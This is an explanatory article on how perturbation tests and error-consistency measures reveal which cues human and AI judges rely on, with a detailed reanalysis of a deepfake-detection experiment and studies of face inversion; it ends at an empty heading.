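# Perturbation tests of what human and model judges rely on

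## How breaking one judge's perception shows what it relies on

In a perturbation test, researchers alter an input and measure how much worse a judge does on it, to learn what information the judge was using. The judge can be a person or a model, such as a radiologist reading a scan or a neural network classifying the same scan. Psychologists have run such tests on people for decades, for instance by turning faces upside down, and researchers now run them on people and AI models side by side. The results bear on spot-checks, a common safeguard in which a person reviews a sample of a model's judgments to decide whether to trust the rest. A spot-check shows how often the person and the model agree, but not whether they agree for the same reasons.

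Suppose a person and a model each sort photographs into cats and dogs, and each is right 90% of the time. The person may go by the outline of the body and the model by the texture of the fur. Outline and fur are cues, features of the input that carry information about the right answer. On ordinary photographs the two cues nearly always agree, because an animal with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur, so a judge gives much the same answers whichever cue it uses. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list in different ways but return the same result, so the output doesn't show which one ran. Two judges can also look well aligned on clear images merely because neither makes many errors there, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*

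A selective perturbation is a change to the input that helps separate the effects of different cues. It is meant to damage one cue, or one judge's way of processing it, and leave the rest usable. If smoothing away an animal's fur lowers a judge's accuracy while the outline stays visible, that is evidence that the judge was relying on the fur. Reliance is how much a judge's accuracy depends on a cue, measured by the accuracy lost when the cue is removed.

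A judge's score on altered items should therefore be compared with its own score on unaltered ones. Suppose a person scores 70% on both sharp and blurred photographs, while a model scores 97% on the sharp ones and 85% on the blurred ones. Blurring lowered the model's score by 12 points and left the person's unchanged, so the model's higher score on blurred photographs doesn't show that it relies less on fine detail. The person's lower score has some other cause, such as a poor screen or fatigue. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) used this method to compare radiologists with neural networks in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. They thought it infeasible to test both under exactly the same conditions, so they measured how each one's performance changed from its own results on unaltered images, then compared the changes.

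### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Both judges sort cats from dogs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Blurring a photograph removes the fur texture but keeps the outline. Shuffling cuts the photograph into small tiles and rearranges them, which destroys the outline but keeps the fur texture.

| | Intact | Blurred | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 88% | 62% |
| Model | 90% | 64% | 87% |

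The intact and blurred columns alone form a two-by-two comparison, in which blurring lowers the person's accuracy by 2 points and the model's by 26. If we treat 2 points as noise, this is a single dissociation, meaning that a perturbation lowers one judge's accuracy and not the other's. One might conclude that the model relies on fine detail and the person does not.

With the shuffled column, the pattern reverses, and the person loses 28 points while the model loses 3. This is a double dissociation because each perturbation hurts only one judge, and the two hurt different judges.

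The logic comes from the study of brain injury, where researchers compare patients and the perturbation is a lesion. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two famous cases. After surgery, the patient HM could repeat a string of six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. HM's case alone fits a theory in which everything passes through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and HM lost only the last stage. KF's case does not fit that theory, and it moved opinion towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

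### Why one drop proves little

A single dissociation often occurs simply because one condition was harder. Davies quotes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words demand more, so a damaged system fails on them first, and the pattern is no reason to think that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact. In the cat-and-dog example, the model may just be the more fragile judge, whose performance would suffer from any damage to the image.

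Comparing drops in percentage points can also mislead, because the size of a drop depends partly on where the judge starts. A judge who starts at 55% on a two-way choice can lose only 5 points before reaching chance. Near 100%, the same damage lowers the score by fewer points. Suppose that blurring divides every judge's odds of being right by 4.5. A judge who starts at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to 22 to 1, or about 96%. A judge who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The first loses 3 points and the second loses 23, although the blur affected both equally.

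Even careful researchers can run into this problem. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, re-examined nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two separate mental processes. The usual statistics assume that a score changes in proportion to the underlying mental quantity. Stephens and colleagues assumed only that the score never falls as that quantity rises, and found that a single underlying quantity could then account for many of the dissociations.

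Matching the two judges on intact items, as in the table, gives their scores equal room to fall, but one judge could still be more fragile in general. The crossed pattern rules this out. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove the general result for any two measures in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. Suppose a single quantity, robustness, determines how well a judge copes with every kind of damaged image, and more of it never lowers a score. The person beats the model on blurred images, so the person must have more robustness, but the model beats the person on shuffled images, so the model must have more. Both cannot be true, so a single quantity of this kind cannot explain the results in the table.

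This inference depends on each judge outperforming the other under one of the two perturbations. Davies, following Shallice, separates this from a weaker pattern that people also call a double dissociation, in which each judge merely has a different worst condition. Suppose the person scores 88% on blurred images and 75% on shuffled ones, while the model scores 55% and 65%. The person does worse with shuffling and the model does worse with blurring, but the person outscores the model on both. A single scale of robustness explains this result if, as robustness falls, accuracy on blurred images holds up at first and then collapses, while accuracy on shuffled images declines steadily.

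### What the critics of double dissociation add

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, thought "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. Few would now go that far. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that one can construct a single process that mimics either a single or a double dissociation. They also objected that the method assumes manipulations that affect only one process, an assumption they expected most psychologists to reject. They proposed a stricter pattern, the reversed association, in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij later worked out in *Beyond Existence* which assumptions each pattern needs. A crossed double dissociation is enough to reject a single process only if we assume that more of the underlying process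 always improves performance.

The assumption can fail with images. Two judges might share one mechanism but differ in how much weight it gives to fine detail relative to outline. More weight on detail helps with shuffled photographs and hurts with blurred ones, so this difference alone would produce the crossed table above. That is a serious objection for a psychologist counting mental processes, since there is only one mechanism. It matters much less for someone comparing a person with a model, who already knows that a brain and a neural network are separate systems and is testing for differences in the cues they rely on, including how heavily they weight detail.

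Other objections to double dissociations apply more strongly here. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater uses two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely to challenge the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. By the same reasoning, a person and a model might share most of their cues and dissociate only on the few they do not share, so a double dissociation shows that their reliance differs but not by how much. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (reissued 2022), Juola and Plunkett built a network with a single mechanism and still obtained apparent double dissociations, which they attributed to the tails of a normal distribution. Anyone who tests dozens of models against dozens of distortions will likewise find some double dissociations by chance, and should check them on fresh items and, where possible, on retrained copies of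 the model.

Davies's own position seems the right one to adopt. He accepts that double dissociations can occur without separate systems. In Shallice's example, two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a perfect double dissociation, although the cells that serve the two regions do not belong to separate systems. Davies denies that such counterexamples invalidate the method. Evidence does not entail a theory in any science, and a double dissociation is useful because it shifts the balance of evidence between rival explanations.

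Another reason to prefer a double dissociation is that it tolerates insensitive measures. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares a measure to a barometer. A single dissociation relies on a barometer showing no change, which is safe only if the needle never sticks. A double dissociation relies on two needles moving in opposite directions, which they can still do if they sometimes stick, as long as neither systematically moves the wrong way. A single dissociation would treat the person's 2-point loss under blurring as no change, but with a hundred images the real effect could be several times as large.

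### Two readings of a drop, and two of no drop

Even a clean difference between judges doesn't explain why either one became less accurate. The judge may have needed the cue, or the altered image may only have been unfamiliar. A network trained only on sharp photographs can make mistakes on blurred ones because they are new to it, even if the blur removed nothing it used. Machine-learning researchers call this difference between training and test inputs distribution shift. The usual control is to retrain the model on altered images, as Makino and colleagues did. Retraining radiologists on filtered scans is impractical, as they point out, so the two explanations can't be fully separated for human judges.

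Makino and colleagues argue that knowing exactly what a perturbation removes matters more than whether it resembles anything in a clinic. Testing a model on scans from another hospital is realistic, and a drop in accuracy there is worth knowing about, but so much changes between hospitals that the drop can't be traced to a particular cue. A blur filter, by contrast, removes detail below a known size.

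If the score does not drop, the result is just as ambiguous, because the judge may not have used the cue or may have used another in its place. Suppose a second model can recognise a cat from either its fur or its outline. It scores 90% on intact photographs, 89% when they are blurred and 88% when they are shuffled, which suggests that it relies on neither cue. When the same photographs are both blurred and shuffled, it scores 52%, close to guessing. Researchers can detect this substitution by removing cues together or by building images in which the cues indicate different answers. Removing one cue without changing the score shows only that the judge could manage without it on those items, not that the cue is irrelevant.

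### Measuring whether two judges fail on the same items

A different approach does without a hypothesis about cues and looks at which items each judge gets wrong. If two judges use the same evidence in the same way, they should stumble on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure of this, error consistency, by adapting a statistic called Cohen's kappa that social scientists use for agreement between raters. It counts two judges as agreeing on an item when both are right or both are wrong, and then discounts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

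κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For judges whose errors are unrelated, and whose accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 images. By chance, they should both be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they should agree on 68. If they instead agree on 84, with both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ is 0 when the judges' errors overlap no more than chance predicts, 1 when they fail on exactly the same images, and negative when they tend to fail on different ones.

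Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two judges are equally accurate, κ equals the share of items on which one could have copied the other's result, right or wrong, while drawing the rest independently. Copying on half the items would give a κ of 0.5.

Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go, even when two judges use similar methods. Suppose one judge is right on 95 of 100 images and the other on 60. They can agree on at most 65 images, with both right on 60 and both wrong on 5. Chance alone predicts agreement on 59 (57 both right, 2 both wrong), so the highest possible κ is (0.65 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.15. If only one judge is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

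A perturbation that impairs one judge more than the other pushes their accuracies apart, which lowers the maximum possible κ. Error consistency may therefore fall for purely arithmetical reasons in the most interesting experiments. If the person scores 88% on blurred images and the model scores 64%, a low κ reflects both a difference in which images they find hard and a difference in how many.

The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per judge and an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. When they recomputed the benchmark with confidence intervals, the gap between people and models held up, but many of the differences between models did not. Xu and colleagues add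 that a κ between a person and a model should be accompanied by a κ between two people. If people disagree about which images are hard, a model can't be expected to agree with them.

Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two judges to share a strategy, because different strategies can produce the same errors, just as the two sorting programs return the same list. Error consistency, measured by κ, can reveal a difference that nobody thought to look for, but a low κ does not identify the cue responsible. A selective perturbation can then test a guess about that cue.

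### Performance, competence and a fair test

Both methods compare behaviour, which can differ for superficial reasons. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know things fall, and that they drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance. Firestone complains that researchers who compare people with machines rarely make this kind of allowance.

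Firestone's remedy is to put people and machines under the same constraints before interpreting a difference between them. Human eyes blur what they take in, while a network receives every pixel, so the network may respond to detail that never reaches a person's brain. Firestone therefore suggested giving machines human-like limits on acuity. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, that blurring images before a model classifies them raises its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37. In other tests, the person needs the added constraint. A network with a fixed list of labels must choose one even for a meaningless pattern, while a person can say that it looks like nothing much, so a fair test gives the person the same list.

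In other cases the task itself has to differ between people and networks. Firestone describes experiments in which people recognised an object from a small cropped patch, but their accuracy collapsed once the patch shrank below a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and the experimenters concluded that only people depend on all-or-nothing features. But they had chosen the patches to suit people. When another team chose patches to suit the network, the network's accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.

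Firestone treats the remaining difference, that people and networks needed different patches, as comparatively minor. That judgment fits his question of whether the two have the same kind of mind. But to decide whether a person can vouch for a model's verdicts, we mainly need to know which parts of the image each relies on. If these differ, the network uses evidence that the person may never check, even if the two are alike in every other respect.

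Some differences between people and models can remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone's example is a study that trained nine convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, on simple abstract drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Blurry human eyesight could not explain the difference, since people did better, and neither could the answer options, since people and networks chose between the same two. Firestone therefore took the failure as evidence of a real gap in what the networks could represent.

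## Deepfake videos shown upside down, split and masked

Firestone also helped run a large experiment in which people and a model tried to spot deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has swapped one person's face for another's or changed what someone appears to say. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein and colleagues turned videos upside down, split the faces in them or covered the eyes, and measured how much worse people and the model did on the same altered videos. In the abstract of the journal version (2022), they concluded that the alterations hindered people "while mostly not affecting the model's performance". The exception was inversion, the best-known way to disrupt face perception, which hurt the model more than it hurt people.

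### The contest winner and the 50 videos

The machine was Selim Seferbekov's winning model from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook and several partners ran in 2019 and 2020 with a million dollars in prizes. Meta reported in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) that the contest drew 2,114 entrants and that the winning model classified 65.18% of a hidden set of videos correctly. A face detector finds the face in 32 still frames of a video, neural networks score each cropped face, and the model combines the scores into a probability that the video is fake.

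Groh and colleagues tested 15,016 people in two experiments. In the first, 5,524 visitors to a website saw a deepfake next to the real video it was made from and tried to pick the fake. Of the 882 visitors who judged at least ten pairs, 82% were more accurate than the contest's winning model, which scored 65%. That comparison favours the people, who could see the original, while the model judged other videos one at a time. Turning both videos upside down lowered people's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

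In the second experiment, people and the model judged the same videos, so their results can be compared directly. Groh and colleagues drew 50 at random from the contest's test videos, half of them fake. Each lasted ten seconds and showed unknown actors saying nothing controversial, so viewers had to rely mostly on what they could see. Of the 9,492 participants, 304 were paid recruits chosen to mirror the US population, and the other 9,188 found the website on their own. Participants saw one video at a time and moved a slider between "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" and "100% confidence this is a DeepFake".

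On unaltered videos, the recruits chose the right side of the slider 66% of the time and the website visitors 69%. The model was right on 80%, well above its contest score, probably because of the choice of videos. Half of the hidden contest set came from the internet, and *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports the winner's log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, separately for each half. It was 0.20 on the contest's own videos and 0.66 on those from the internet, where answering "50%" every time would have scored about 0.69. The model was therefore accurate on the contest's own kind of video, which this experiment used, but did little better than guessing on internet videos.

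### Why a split or masked face should be harder to judge

Groh and colleagues chose the three alterations because most people process faces holistically, taking in the parts and their relations together instead of checking eyes, nose and mouth one by one. Psychologists infer this partly from experiments in which people are worse at recognizing faces that are upside down or have misaligned parts.

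Inversion leaves every feature visible but shows the face in an orientation that people rarely see. Splitting cuts the face horizontally and shifts the two halves out of alignment. Someone who inspected the face part by part could still examine both halves, so a loss of accuracy suggests that the alignment mattered. The third alteration, a thin black bar over the eyes, disrupts the view of the whole face but is less selective, because it also hides any flaw in the eyes. A drop in accuracy could then mean that viewers could no longer perceive the face as a whole, or only that they had been looking at the eyes.

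If people detect deepfakes partly by noticing that a face as a whole looks wrong, all three alterations should make them less accurate. A detector that relies on small local flaws, such as a smudged edge, should lose less accuracy when the face is split, since most of those flaws are still there.

### What each alteration cost

Each video had a one-in-two chance of appearing unaltered and a one-in-six chance of each of the three alterations. Groh and colleagues also ran the model on all four versions of every video. They scored people and the model by the confidence each placed on the right answer, so someone who was 82% sure a video was fake scored 82 if it was fake and 18 if it was real. The table gives their regression estimates in points on that scale, with standard errors in brackets.

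| | Recruited people | Website visitors | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered videos | 65.5 (0.9) | 67.9 (0.2) | 81.3 (3.0) |
| Change when inverted | −4.3 (1.4) | −5.3 (0.4) | −12.1 (4.2) |
| Change when split | −6.1 (1.6) | −7.0 (0.5) | +1.1 (4.2) |
| Change with eye bar | −4.4 (1.5) | −4.0 (0.4) | −0.3 (4.2) |

All three alterations reliably lowered the scores of both groups of people. The recruits also gave more wrong answers, so the drop in their score, which mixes confidence with correctness, was not only due to their being less sure. They were right on 67% of unaltered videos, 62% of inverted ones, 60% of split ones and 63% of those with the eye bar, not counting responses at exactly 50%.

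The alterations led to different kinds of mistake. Among recruits, inversion lowered accuracy on real videos by 9.1 points and had no detectable effect on fakes, so upside-down real faces apparently began to look fake. Splitting and the eye bar mainly lowered accuracy on fakes, by 7.7 and 6.3 points, as one would expect if they hid signs of tampering. The much larger group of website visitors showed the same pattern, though less strongly. If all three alterations work by disrupting a single holistic process, it's not obvious why inversion should produce false alarms and the other two misses.

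Groh and colleagues also did not control for general disruption with an alteration that spoiled the video just as much but left the face intact, such as a bar across the actor's chest. Holistic processing is a reasonable explanation for the drop in human accuracy, but the experiment does not rule out that people do worse on any strange-looking video. Surprise alone is unlikely to account for the result, because the recruits had seen examples of each alteration beforehand.

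### Why inversion hurt the model

The model's 12.1-point drop may reflect only the distribution shift to inverted faces, so it does not imply that the model processes faces holistically. The training recipe, which Seferbekov published under the username selimsef in *A prize winning solution for DFDC challenge*, randomly mirrored faces left to right and tilted them by up to 10 degrees, but never turned them upside down. The face detector that runs first may also have struggled with inverted faces, so the drop might not come from the networks that judge the face.

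The same training method may explain why the eye bar made no visible difference. Seferbekov blanked out parts of the face during training so that the networks would not depend on any one region, and a black bar over the eyes closely resembles those blanked-out parts. Several other leading entrants did the same, according to Meta. Across the contest entries, a cartoon dog filter that covered the nose and mouth was among the easier overlays to handle, while a flower crown that covered part of the forehead was the hardest. The contest had therefore shown that the models could tolerate a partly covered face before Groh and colleagues ran their experiment, although this tolerance did not depend in any simple way on how much of the face was covered.

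Groh and colleagues suggest that the model's robustness to splitting and masking "may be a bug". A model that has overfitted to the flaws of particular deepfake programs can find those flaws in a scrambled face, but may miss a fake made in another way.

### Is the difference between people and the model real?

People lost 6.1 points when the videos were split, and the model had no detectable loss. This doesn't establish a single dissociation, because the model's standard error is 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for its change under splitting runs from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 9.3, which includes a loss as large as the human one. With the eye bar, the interval extends to a loss of 8.5 points, almost twice the human loss in that condition.

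Testing the claim properly requires comparing the two losses with each other, not each with zero. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. For splitting, the difference is 6.1 + 1.1 = 7.2 points, with a standard error of √(1.6² + 4.2²) ≈ 4.5. The table below gives the same calculation for all three alterations, using the recruited participants.

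| | Human loss minus model loss | Standard error | 95% interval | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | −7.8 | 4.4 | −16.5 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Splitting | 7.2 | 4.5 | −1.6 to 16.0 | 0.4 |
| Eye bar | 4.1 | 4.5 | −4.6 to 12.8 | 0.9 |

All three intervals include zero, so no single alteration demonstrably hurt one judge more than the other. Using the website visitors barely narrows the intervals, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the model.

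The model's standard error of 4.2 points equals the value for two unrelated samples of 50 videos (0.210 × √(2/50) = 0.042, where 0.210 is the spread of the model's scores), but the altered and unaltered videos are the same 50. A paired analysis, which averages the per-video changes in score, would be more precise because it removes the variation caused by some videos being harder than others. If the model's scores on the two versions of a video have a correlation of r and are about equally spread out, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.9 points instead of 4.2.

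The last column of the table shows roughly how strong that correlation would have to be for the interval to exclude zero, if the estimates stayed the same. For inversion and splitting, a weak correlation would be enough, and the same network's outputs for two versions of one video would probably be correlated at least that strongly. For the eye bar, the correlation would have to be about 0.9, so that comparison may well stay unresolved.

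Even the existing figures support one difference between the judges, if the two alterations are first compared within each judge. Inversion lowered the model's performance by 13.2 points more than splitting did, but lowered the recruits' by 1.8 points less. That 15-point gap has a standard error of no more than about 4.7, so it is too large to attribute to chance. People and the model are therefore vulnerable to different things, though neither alteration alone is enough to prove it.

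This is still not the crossed double dissociation described earlier, because the model scored higher than the average recruit on every version, by 69 to 61 even on inverted videos. A single scale of robustness could in principle produce that pattern. The model also started further above the guessing score of 50, by 31.3 points compared with the recruits' 15.5. Inversion lowered the recruits' score by 4.3 points and the model's by 12.1, but the gap is much smaller as a share of their advantage over guessing, at 28% and 39%. The model also put at least 97% on the right answer for 26 of the 50 unaltered videos, so an alteration could weaken the evidence in those videos considerably before the score changed.

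The result also covers only one model and 50 videos. The standard errors for people are small because there were many viewers, and they indicate how much the averages would vary with new viewers of the same videos. The losses varied between videos. Among website visitors, splitting reliably lowered accuracy on 14 of the 50 videos, and inversion and the eye bar on 22 each. A different set of 50 could therefore shift the human averages by more than the table suggests.

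### People did not notice that they were doing worse

Inversion lowered the recruits' reported confidence by 2 points. Groh and colleagues detected no fall in confidence from splitting or the eye bar, although these lowered accuracy by 6.1 and 4.4 points, respectively. The group of website visitors was large enough for tiny effects to be detectable. Their confidence fell under all three alterations, but only by between half a point and one point.

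This is one of the more worrying results in the experiment for anyone who relies on human reviewers. Reviewers whose face perception is impaired may remain as confident as usual, so asking how sure they are would not reveal the problem. Overall, medium- and high-confidence answers were far more accurate than low-confidence ones, but confidence did not reflect the loss of accuracy caused by these alterations.

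### Which videos each judge got wrong

The crowd verdict, which averages the recruits' answers for each video, was right on 38 of the 50 unaltered videos, and the model was right on 40. The crowd and the model got few of the same videos wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd right | 30 | 8 |
| Crowd wrong | 10 | 2 |

Groh and colleagues counted between 5 and 12 videos that only the crowd got wrong, depending on which participants they averaged. The crowd and the model both failed on an extremely blurry video and on one shot from a low angle with glare on the actress's glasses. Only the model failed on eight other videos, but it gave six of them a score of 0.50, which favors neither real nor fake.

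The judges agreed on 32 of 50 videos, or 64%. Their accuracies alone would lead us to expect 65.6%, so κ, the error consistency measure from the previous section, is about −0.05. Fifty videos are far too few for a precise figure, but these results show no sign that the same videos were hard for people and the model.

The crowd misjudged twelve videos, ten of them fakes that it took for real. The model misjudged ten, of which four were fakes and six were real. The model did much worse on real videos when two people were in the shot, but the human participants had no such trouble. Humans and the model both did better on fakes with a flickering face, so they both seem to use at least that cue.

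### What happened when people saw the model's answer

After each answer, participants saw the model's probability that the video was fake and could revise their own estimate. They did so in 24% of trials, and recruited participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. The crowd's average answer after seeing the model's predictions outperformed both the model and the unaided crowd, as one would hope when judges make different mistakes.

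The improvement depended on the model being right. People's accuracy rose by an average of 10.4% on the 40 videos that the model classified correctly, but fell by 2.7% on the other 10. The median participant spent 22 seconds on the first answer and 3 seconds deciding whether to change it, which left little time to judge whether to trust the model.

Groh and colleagues also showed participants a few videos of political leaders, which they excluded from the main results. The model gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake. Participants answered correctly 56% of the time before seeing that figure and 34% afterwards. On a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, which the model gave an 8% chance of being fake, correct answers fell from 70% to 55%. These fakes altered lip movements, but the model had trained on swapped faces, which Groh and colleagues suggest is why it was confidently wrong.

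On the political videos, people could also consider whether Kim or Putin would say such a thing in English. Yet splitting the face lowered accuracy on the Putin deepfake by 20.7 points, far more than on the average video, even though it left the words and setting unchanged. People seem to have relied heavily on the face as well, at least for that video. The model's prediction then led many of them away from a correct answer they had reached with evidence the model did not use.

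### People and detectors in 2026

Whether people or detectors judge better depends on the material, especially on whether the detector was trained on similar material. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested about 2,000 students on still images of faces and a similar number on videos. A neural network classified 97% of the still images correctly, while students classified 49% correctly, no better than guessing. On videos, students were correct 63% of the time and the better of two detectors 49%.

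The videos came from the same contest dataset that Groh and colleagues used, so the two experiments are easy to compare. The human figures are close, at 66% and 63%. The machine figures differ much more, at 80% and 49%, because the contest winner had trained on that dataset and the detectors in the newer experiment, both older designs, had not. The 49% is therefore a poor guide to how well a current detector could do with suitable training, but it is a reason for caution about using one on unfamiliar videos.

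Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, made a broader comparison, with 200 people and 95 detectors. Judging individually, people averaged 74% accuracy on a standard benchmark and detectors 61%. On new videos that volunteers had filmed at home, people averaged 78% and detectors 54%. Pooling judgments helped both groups. On the benchmark, the pooled detectors reached 87%, the pooled people 89%, and a mixture of the two 94%. On the home videos, the pooled detectors reached only 61%, and adding them to the pooled human verdicts did not improve accuracy.

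Postiglione and colleagues also stress that no video led both the pooled people and the pooled detectors to a confident mistake. This is not strong evidence that their judgments are complementary, because such mistakes were rare. On the benchmark, people made 19 and the detectors made 1 in about a thousand videos. On the home videos, the counts were 8 and 7. If the mistakes were unrelated, the expected overlap would be less than a tenth of a video. The finding is consistent with independent errors, but an overlap was very unlikely unless the errors were strongly linked.

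In their data, detectors did better on videos with better colour balance and worse when the eyes were further apart in the frame, but neither feature reliably predicted human accuracy. Faces that happened to be partly covered were no harder for humans or detectors. These correlations across different videos only hint at which cues matter, since a naturally covered face may differ from an uncovered one in many other ways.

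Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026) ran an experiment closer to a selective perturbation in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*. They reduced each face to moving dots on a black background, which removes skin, edges and lighting but keeps the facial motion. The 89 participants were right 50.5% of the time, so the motion was apparently not enough for them. A model working from measurements of facial movement scored 55% on the same 40 videos. On the 16 videos where faces showed emotion, the majority human verdict matched the model's 81% of the time. But the movement features that mattered most to the model had no relation to human accuracy, and people and the model were not reliably wrong about the same videos. This is a direct example of matching verdicts without apparent reliance on the same evidence, though the agreement figure is uncertain because it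 comes from so few videos.

People's accuracy also depends on the program that made the fake, and newer programs don't always produce more convincing faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on still faces from five generators. Before training, people were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, about 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and 75% to 82% with GPT-5. The students in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' experiment scored 49% on StyleGAN2 faces, so their score reflects one of the hardest cases rather than a general inability to judge still images.

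Guo and colleagues suggest that people can recognize the newer faces by their overly polished look, without finding any particular flaw. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, likewise propose training people to use their global impressions of a face, and argue that teaching them to look for specific flaws has largely failed. Guo and colleagues' results are more encouraging about teaching flaws, since lessons on what to look for raised accuracy in 13 of 20 conditions. People can evidently use both global impressions and specific flaws. Testing them on inverted or split faces before and after each type of training could show which of the two a lesson had strengthened.

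None of these 2026 experiments turned faces upside down, split them or put a bar over the eyes, so they do not show whether current detectors would respond as the contest winner did. Adding videos would help a repeat of the test more than adding participants. With about 400 videos instead of 50, the model's standard error would fall to 1.5 points, about the same as the recruited participants', even without a paired analysis.

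## Upside-down faces in networks trained on faces

The deepfake detector scored 12 points lower when videos were turned upside down. In people, inversion harms the recognition of faces more than that of most other things, and psychologists have treated this as a sign of how people perceive faces for more than fifty years. Neural networks trained to identify faces have the same weakness, but a network can acquire it simply by learning to identify upright faces, so the weakness doesn't show that networks process faces as people do.

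### What inversion does to people

In *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, Yin (1969) showed 26 people series of 40 pictures, with each picture shown for three seconds. They then saw pairs of pictures and had to pick the one in each pair that they had seen before. The pictures in a series were either all upright or all inverted. The table gives the average number of mistakes in 12 pairs, where guessing would produce 6.

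| | Upright | Inverted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 | 3.46 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 | 1.19 |
| Stick figures in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 | 0.92 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 | 0.20 |

Psychologists call the larger loss for faces the face inversion effect. People rarely see houses upside down either, so unfamiliar orientation alone does not explain why the loss was about three times as large for faces. Yin therefore proposed two factors, a general one that affects anything people usually see upright and another that affects only faces.

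Faces were also the easiest pictures to remember upright, so inversion may have hurt them more only because their scores had more room to drop. To check this, Yin compared sketches of faces with drawings of faceless figures in period costume, which were easier to remember than the faces in both orientations. Inversion raised mistakes from 1.35 to 2.69 out of nine pairs for faces, and from 0.48 to 0.78 for costumes. The costumes started near a perfect score, but inversion still affected faces more when measured in odds. The odds of a mistake rose about 2.4-fold for faces and 1.7-fold for costumes.

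This control is weak because Yin tested each increase against zero but didn't test the two increases against each other. The first experiment is more convincing because faces went from the easiest kind of picture to the hardest when inverted. A single scale of difficulty can't produce that reversal, for the same reason that a single scale of robustness can't produce a crossed double dissociation.

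Participants told Yin that they remembered most pictures by a distinguishing feature but faces by a general impression. None could form such an impression of an inverted face. This is roughly what psychologists now mean when they say inversion disrupts holistic processing.

The special factor may not be limited to faces. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, found that dog experts had as much trouble with inverted dogs as people have with inverted faces. They attributed the effect to expertise at telling apart individuals that share the same basic layout. Later studies of experts on birds and cars gave mixed results, and most found a smaller effect than for faces.

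A well-known illusion suggests more specifically what people miss in an inverted face. Thompson (1980) introduced it in *Margaret Thatcher* with a portrait of the British prime minister in which only the eyes and mouth are flipped vertically. The face looks grotesque when the portrait is upright but almost normal when the whole picture is upside down.

Murray, Yong and Rhodes (2000), in *Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces*, asked people to rate how bizarre faces looked at different angles. The ratings changed steadily with rotation for faces with whitened eyes and blackened teeth, but abruptly between 90 and 120 degrees for faces whose eyes and mouth were flipped or out of place. This suggests that inversion has a particular effect on the perception of spatial relations, besides making everything a little harder. But, as with the dogs, faces may not be unique. Baker, Stone and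 Kaufman (2014), in *Thatcher's Britain*, produced strong Thatcher effects with other images that have a familiar layout and a usual way up.

### The Thatcher index

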